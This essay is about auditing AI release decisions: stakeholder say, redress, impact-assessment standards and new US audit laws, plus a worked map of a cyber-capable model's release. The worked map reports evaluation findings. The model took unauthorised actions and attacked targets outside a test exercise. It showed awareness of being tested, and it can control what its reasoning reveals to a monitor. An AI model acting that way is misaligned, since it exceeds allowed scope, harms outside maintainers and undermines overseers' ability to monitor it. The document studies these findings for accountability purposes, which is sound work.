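A group was heard if its members or their representative commented before the decision, and the record includes what changed as a result or why nothing did. An auditor can check this by choosing one comment and tracing whether it reached the person who made the decision. If it was logged in a spreadsheet and went no further, the group was not heard.

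To check redress, the auditor follows one real case to its end. The man with chest pain complained to the hospital, the hospital asked the AI company, and the company replied that its contract allowed the update. If no real case exists, the auditor can submit a test complaint, because many complaints procedures look good on paper but fail when somebody tries to use them, for example at night.

Tests of the model itself need enough cases for each group. If a model handles *n* randomly chosen urgent messages without a miss, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*. With 300 messages, that limit is 1 in 100. But if hospitals spread 300 test messages evenly over ten languages, each language gets only 30, and the limit for Portuguese is almost 1 in 10 even if the model misses none of the Portuguese messages.

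### Writing the findings

A finding names a gap, its evidence and a remedy. US government auditors use a similar form, in which they compare what they found with what the rules require and explain the cause and the effect. "Stakeholder engagement could be stronger" is not a finding, because nobody can tell what went wrong or when it will be fixed. This is one:

- **Gap:** The head of product approved the update without seeing that it missed more urgent cases among patients writing in a second language.
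- **Evidence:** The safety team's results of 26 February include the figures. The summary of 2 March does not.
- **Remedy:** From 1 May, every approval form shows missed cases by language, and the head of product cannot approve a form with an empty field. The head of safety is responsible for the change.

The auditor should also distinguish between "the company did not consult patients", "the company has no record of consulting patients" and "the company refused to show its records". These findings need different remedies, and only the first is a definite finding about whether patients were consulted.

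### What impact assessments cover

Companies and public bodies already use several standard methods to assess how AI affects people. An auditor can take questions and records from these methods, but the methods differ in whose decision they cover.

The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, organisations that follow the framework specify why they are building a system and who the stakeholders are. They also gather feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. The framework is unusually useful for auditing decision rights because it calls for an explicit decision on whether to go ahead and for someone to be responsible for switching the system off.

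ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, including effects from foreseeable misuse. HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2024, assesses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the most useful for examining how a deployment affects people. Its users analyse the context, plan how to involve stakeholders, rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility, and plan how to reduce harms and provide remedies.

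Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the four that is legally binding. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using certain high-risk systems, these deployers must describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how to complain. They don't have to consult anyone in those groups, though a non-binding recital suggests that they could.

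Deployers were due to begin these assessments in August 2026. An amending law then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the systems that Article 27 covers is 2 December 2027.

| Instrument | What users must consider about affected people | Does it reach a developer's release decision? | Force |
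|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Who they are, likely effects, outside feedback | Yes, if the developer adopts it | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society | Yes, if the developer adopts it | Voluntary |
| HUDERIA | Who they are, how to involve them, severity, remedies | In principle, but it works best for a known use | Voluntary |
| Article 27 | Groups, specific harms, complaints | No, only a deployer's use | Binding on some deployers |

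A public hospital in Lisbon that used a chatbot to triage emergency patients would probably have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. It would also have to update the assessment if it believed that anything the assessment covers had changed. To do so, the hospital would need to know that the AI company's new model behaves differently, and Article 27 does not require the company to assess how the update would affect the hospital's patients.

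None of the four methods requires anyone to trace a cost to the people who ultimately bear it, so an assessor could complete all four without learning that the insurer's members bear one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also points out that most AI risk standards were written when each system had a narrow purpose. They therefore suit a hospital's chatbot better than the general-purpose model behind it.

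### Earlier work on AI audits

The best-known procedure for auditing AI inside a company comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Auditors work through five stages: scoping (deciding what to examine and considering its likely social effects), mapping (identifying the people involved), artifact collection (gathering design documents), testing, and reflection (weighing the results and planning repairs). They do this before launch, while the company can still change the product.

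This order still works, and the procedure above borrows from it. But the 2020 method measures a system against the company's own ethical principles, and the auditors work for the same company as the people they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors can share their employer's biases, but accepted this because those auditors could read documents that outsiders rarely saw.

Two years later, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied the auditors themselves in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithmic audits, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. One of their recommendations was that auditors directly involve the people most likely to be harmed, which suggests that this was not yet routine. The survey relied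 on auditors' own reports, so it is better evidence of their habits and opinions than of whether their audits prevented any harm.

The outside evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 have far better access than most auditors had in 2022, but their published tasks do not include asking patients or householders how a release affected them.

### The new audit laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state to regulate large frontier developers and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, SB 315, had support from both parties, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate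 Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it and meets the law's other requirements on risk assessment and disclosure. The framework must explain how the developer reviews risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, so the audit covers both kinds of deployment.

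The audit partly covers decision rights. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. Under that wording, an auditor could apply all four tests of a decision right, or could check only that a senior executive has a safety-related title.

Most cost-bearers are out of scope because the framework covers only catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Higher electricity bills and the hospital's missed cases fall far short of this, as they do under OpenAI's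 own framework. Even the known costs of the Hugging Face break-in are far below $1 billion.

California instead regulated the auditors. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. A designated organisation reports to the state each year on its own methods, funding and governance, but does not have to report what it found at any developer.

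Earlier versions of SB 813 went further than the signed law. One would have set up a commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have had judges presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is better for the man with chest pain, who would have struggled to rebut that presumption.

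The law also contains little about the people at risk. The state agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of others, including consumer, labour and civil society groups, so it could leave out all three.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody can sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit therefore covers decision rights and the people who bear the costs only where another law already protects them.

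On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it. An auditor examining a company's controls under the accord could learn a good deal about who can stop a release, but would have no reason to ask who bears its costs unless the company agreed to add that question.

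| Source | What the auditor examines | Decision rights | Cost-bearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's framework and the law; internal controls | Partly | Only possible victims of a catastrophe |
| California SB 813 | AI risks, if someone hires the auditor | If the client includes them | If the client includes them |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Where a state law covers them | Where a state law covers them |
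| White House accord | Whatever the company and its auditor agree | Probably, through internal controls | If the company agrees |

### How audits fail

#### The company sets the scope

Illinois auditors will measure a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The law lists what the framework must address, but a framework that let the chief executive make every decision and the safety team only advise could still pass.

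New York City shows how much can depend on who decides what an audit covers. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, but each employer judges whether its own tool counts. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law or had no tool that it covered. The city reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while state auditors who later reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible problems.

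The safeguard is to have someone other than the company write the scope before the audit begins. Medical researchers similarly register in advance what will count as success in a trial. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the same for reviews of AI, because otherwise "the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed".

#### The company pays the auditor

Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. Illinois and California forbid paying an auditor more for a favourable result. These bans remove the most obvious incentive, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again next year.

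The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

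The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the pooled payment achieved by itself. It is also easier to check a smoke measurement by repeating it than to check whether a vice-president is free to refuse. Still, the result strongly supports letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor, which neither state does.

Auditors may also hope for a job with the company they audit. AB 1405 bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months afterwards, and would also have barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final version, an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as the audit ended, unless that relationship breached the law's general ban on conflicts of interest.

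#### The company withholds records

Under the Illinois law, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

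The copy that goes to the state's emergency agency and attorney general is redacted too. Unless officials obtain the full report some other way, they have to trust the developer that each redaction was necessary. Letting one official read the unredacted report would fix this without revealing anything to competitors or criminals. The auditor should also publish a list of every limit on access, so that exceptions can't expand unnoticed to cover the most important information.

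#### The procedure exists only on paper

Organisations sometimes adopt a procedure because it makes them look responsible, then carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. An auditor who reads only the policies will miss it, because the policies are often excellent even when practice hasn't changed.

The remedy is to check real decisions. Suppose a developer made 40 deployment decisions in a year and bypassed its safety team in five. An auditor who picks ten at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the developer picks the ten, it could leave out all five. The auditor can then run the four tests on each sampled decision and ask for an unannounced drill.

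#### The audit comes too late

Developers sometimes release a new version within a week, so a yearly audit could examine a model that is already many versions out of date. Its findings can still matter if the fault lies in how the company makes decisions, since the next release will go through the same process. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for problems that a developer carries from one model into the next without assessing them. They suggest that developers publish in advance which checks they must finish before the next major step. The AI company behind the hospital's chatbot could commit to installing no further update until it had explained the missed cases from the last one.

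## A worked map of the GPT-6 Astra release

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company published a long safety report the same day, but several entries in a map of this decision are still unknown.

### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged the safeguards good enough for release. People outside the company had 27 days to prepare for a model that might be this capable, but only two days after OpenAI confirmed that it was.

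OpenAI rates a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given a general instruction, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system while experts only supervised.

The security company Irregular also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of its 226 real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. These results are better evidence of a large improvement over Sol than of Critical capability. OpenAI was still right to choose the higher rating, because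 rating Astra too high would cost the company some sales, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It started with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The version for paying customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI at first kept those functions for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access. The limited start was partly for safety, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

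On 29 September OpenAI updated the system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day can do damage when nobody is watching, so launching dots was a separate deployment decision that needs its own map. By then OpenAI had decided to withhold the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the safety tests found

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning it stays closer to what people want and allow. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious unauthorised actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so the rate among customers could be higher or lower.

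The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, including open-source software projects, though it could not reach any real system. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. In a post of 28 September, AISI reported that Astra attacks targets outside the exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models do.

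AISI's and OpenAI's findings can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. OpenAI mainly tested whether Astra respects explicit restrictions, and AISI also found that it nearly always does. Problems arise when an instruction leaves something out. A volunteer who maintains software may then be affected by how carefully a stranger worded Astra's task.

Astra often considered that AISI's test environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's reassuring results. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting.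 Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can happen before it stops the task. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. OpenAI admitted this in its launch-day summary but left out AISI's finding, which it put in the much longer system card, where few customers will look.

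### Three options

The first option was not to release Astra at all. OpenAI's staff could still have used it, as they did before the launch.

The second was limited access. Vetted security teams, and perhaps a few researchers in other fields, would have got the model, while everyone else kept the older models.

The third option was a public release with the strongest cyber functions withheld. OpenAI chose this option and began with a few days of limited access. In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, it justified the wider release as a way to help ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

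### The completed map

The first map covers the option that OpenAI chose. "Unknown" means that the public record doesn't settle the entry.

| Party | Role | Decision rights | Gains | Costs or risks | Say | Redress | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership and board | Decide, gain, partly exposed | Leadership approves; board committee can halt | Sales, reputation | Monitoring costs, lawsuits, lost trust | Full | Can change or withdraw the model | Strong on the outcome; who decided is unknown |
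| Selected testers | Gain, exposed | Own use only | Early access; for some, the strongest defensive functions | Unauthorised actions in their own systems | Some, through feedback; effect unknown | Can report faults; contract terms unknown | Moderate; full list of testers unknown |
| Paying users | Gain, exposed | Own use only; businesses can restrict staff use | A more capable model | Waiting, wrongly stopped tasks, unauthorised actions | None known | Can cancel; can review some stopped tasks | Moderate: many tests, no public count of real failures |
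| Cloud partners | Gain, partly exposed | Whether to offer it; other rights unknown | Fees from customers | Damage to reputation | Unknown | Contract terms unknown | Weak |
| Software maintainers | Exposed, some gain | None | Reports of flaws, sometimes with a fix | Urgent repairs, attacks on their projects | None known | Lawsuit, if they can trace the cause | Moderate: simulations and OpenAI's account |
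| Operators of essential services | Exposed, some gain | None | Defensive tools, if OpenAI admits them | Break-ins and outages | None known | Insurance or lawsuit | Weak: scenarios without published probabilities |
| Rival developers | Gain, exposed | Own releases only | An excuse to relax safeguards if Astra's prove weaker | Lost customers, pressure to hurry | None known | Can compete | Weak: mostly inference |
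| Governments | Some can decide; gain, exposed | US and EU can restrict; AISI can only test | Tools for their own defence | Attacks on public systems, cost of the response | AISI through its tests; others unknown | Orders, fines, lawsuits | Strong on powers, weak on their use here |
| Public abroad | Exposed, some gain | None | Services built on Astra | Fraud, outages, higher prices | None | Lawsuit in theory | Weak |

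Some of these rows need splitting before anyone acts on them, because they group together organizations with unequal means of defending themselves. A large bank may get access to Daybreak and have a hundred people to act on what Astra finds. A water company with one technician probably has neither the access nor the staff, though criminals could attack it too.

The entries for paying users depend on how they reach the model. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to check what happened and continue, but a task that runs through the API simply stops. tbreak reports that Astra is also due on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Paying users had no known say beforehand. When users objected to the staggered launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how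 good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

Business customers have more control. OpenAI lets their administrators limit which websites and applications Astra can use and require approval before important actions. These settings also protect outsiders, but only if an administrator switches them on.

### Who is exposed without a say

Software maintainers, operators of essential services and people in other countries bear risks from this release, and there is no public record that OpenAI asked any of them beforehand. Americans who never use Astra are in much the same position, except that their government could have stopped the release.

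The maintainers' position is the best documented. During its tests Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI reported them to the maintainers and had Astra write some of the fixes. This helps everyone who uses the software, but maintainers have to read each report, check the fix and publish it. If a report takes a volunteer six hours and ten arrive in a month, she spends 60 hours on work she didn't ask for. Ignoring the reports would leave the software less safe, because a criminal with another model might find the same flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* calls AISI's evaluation especially relevant to these maintainers. Socket sells security software, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it is plainly right on this point.

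OpenAI's scenarios for catastrophic misuse include the disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For biological risks, the company held a two-day workshop with 25 outside scientists and biosecurity experts to improve its scenarios. Its account of how it developed the cyber scenarios mentions no similar meeting with the people who run power grids or banks. These operators might have told OpenAI how long they need to install an urgent fix, which matters when a model can find flaws within hours.

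People abroad began preparing after the decision had been made. On 4 September, the day after the release began, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned administrators to get ready. ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026) describes what Astra can do in general but does not identify the systems at risk, because OpenAI was withholding product names until the maintainers had fixed the flaws. Withholding the names is sensible, but it leaves Thai administrators with little to do except install every update quickly.

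These groups are also the last to learn when something goes wrong. OpenAI's business customers can have the monitor alert their security teams. OpenAI describes no such alert for the owner of a system that a customer's agent is attacking, though the owner needs it more.

### If OpenAI had withheld Astra

In the second map, OpenAI keeps Astra for its own staff. Most decision rights stay the same, so the table lists only the changes and shows whether each is based on the record or on judgement.

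| Party | What improves | What gets worse | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership and board | Less risk of lawsuits over customers' use | Lost sales; ground lost to rivals | Record for the lost sales; judgement for the amounts |
| Selected testers | No unauthorised actions in their systems | Lose the new tool and their chance to give feedback | Record for the lost access; judgement for its value |
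| Paying users | No new errors from Astra | Keep an older model or switch to a rival | Record that Astra scores higher; judgement for daily use |
| Cloud partners | Capacity free for other customers | Lost fees | Judgement |
| Software maintainers | Fewer attacks through customers' accounts | Fewer flaws found by other defenders | Judgement |
| Operators of essential services | Less misuse | Some lose a defensive tool | Judgement |
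| Rival developers | More customers, less pressure to hurry | One less precedent for releasing a model this capable | Judgement |
| Governments | Fewer incidents to handle | Lose a tool; the EU may lose legal authority | Judgement; lawyers disagree about the EU's powers |
| Public abroad | Less misuse | Lose services; accidents at OpenAI can still reach them | Judgement |

Withholding a model removes the risk from customers' use of it but leaves the risk from the developer's own tests, which caused the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's simulation was much more like one of those tests than like anything an ordinary subscriber would do. Better isolation of OpenAI's test machines would help a maintainer worried about the simulation's result more than a ban on public access would.

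Withholding could also weaken outside oversight, because the EU's authority over internal use is disputed.

#### How much defenders would lose

The strongest argument against withholding is that defenders would lose a tool, but published figures give two quite different impressions of how good that tool is.

In OpenAI's tests of typical security tasks, Astra and Sol with Daybreak Blue access both completed every task that involved finding, analysing and fixing flaws. On tasks that required proof that a flaw was dangerous, Astra succeeded 92% of the time and Sol 90%. On these figures, a defender who already had Sol would gain little from Astra. But OpenAI designed the tests to check whether its safeguards obstruct defenders, so a perfect score may only mean that the tasks were easy.

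The two models differ much more on Irregular's harder challenges, where Astra solved about two and a half times as many. Each success also cost about a third as much, assuming both models have the same price per unit of text. A hospital trust with a fixed budget would then be able to check about three times as much software.

Whether the release benefits outsiders can depend on which test is the better guide, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose defenders would prevent $400 million of damage with Astra, and the release would cause $100 million of damage through misuse and accidents. If defenders could prevent $350 million with Sol, Astra would add $50 million of protection, and outsiders would be $50 million better off without the release. If they could prevent only $150 million with Sol, Astra would add $250 million of protection, and outsiders would be $150 million worse off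 without the release. Nobody has published real values for any of these amounts.

Defenders also have other models. The UK Government describes giving its teams access to frontier models and letting them build their own cyber defence tools. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that Anthropic and Google also offer their most capable cyber versions only to vetted users. Defenders who qualify can use those instead of Astra. Because all three companies restrict access, a criminal can't easily get the same help elsewhere, so withholding Astra is more effective than it would be if rivals sold everything openly.

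#### Limited access instead

Limited access would have kept most of the defensive benefit. Without Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 2.4% of the tasks that required proving a flaw was dangerous. The public version helps people write and repair ordinary code, but advanced defensive work depends on vetted access, which OpenAI could have offered without a public release.

The case for the wider release therefore rests on everything else Astra does, such as office work and scientific research. These benefits may well be large, but they go first to people who pay for the model, and others bear part of the added risk. Someone who thinks the safeguards will work can reasonably accept this. The evidence that they prevent misuse is fairly good, since four private firms tried to get round them and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The evidence that they prevent the model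 from taking unauthorised actions is weaker.

Limited access also has a drawback, because OpenAI would choose who gets the advantage, and anyone it refused would have to trust its reasons.

### Questions for an auditor

Six questions follow from the gaps in the map. Public documents answer none of them fully.

1. Who approved the release, and what had they read? According to OpenAI's system card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The public version of that report doesn't name the person who decided or state whether the board committee reviewed the release. The auditor should also ask whether the decision-maker saw AISI's result, and what changed because of it.

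2. How many of the flaws that Astra found were still open on 3 September? The system card confirms that OpenAI was reporting flaws to maintainers, and rightly leaves out the details. A count would reveal nothing useful to a criminal, and it would show how much unfinished work the release left to others.

3. Which operators of essential services did OpenAI consult, and how much time did they need? The system card describes the scenarios but no consultation. The 27 days between the first announcement and the release are on record. Only the operators can tell an auditor whether that was enough.

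4. How often does the monitor miss a harmful action or stop a harmless one in real use? The system card covers tests, and OpenAI's post of 1 September warns users about mistaken stops. OpenAI holds the figures from live use. An auditor should ask for them separately for each way of reaching the model, because the monitor doesn't cover one of the API's interfaces and can't automatically pause some tasks on another.

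5. What would make OpenAI restrict or withdraw Astra? The company wrote in the system card that it would not accept further decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that they behave well. It gave no figure for the limit. Without one, nobody outside can tell whether a later model has crossed it.

6. Who pays when Astra harms someone who isn't a customer? Neither the post of 1 September nor OpenAI's launch-day summary offers outsiders compensation or a place to complain. An auditor could test this by reporting an invented attack on a small software project, as its maintainer would, and recording who replies and how long it takes.
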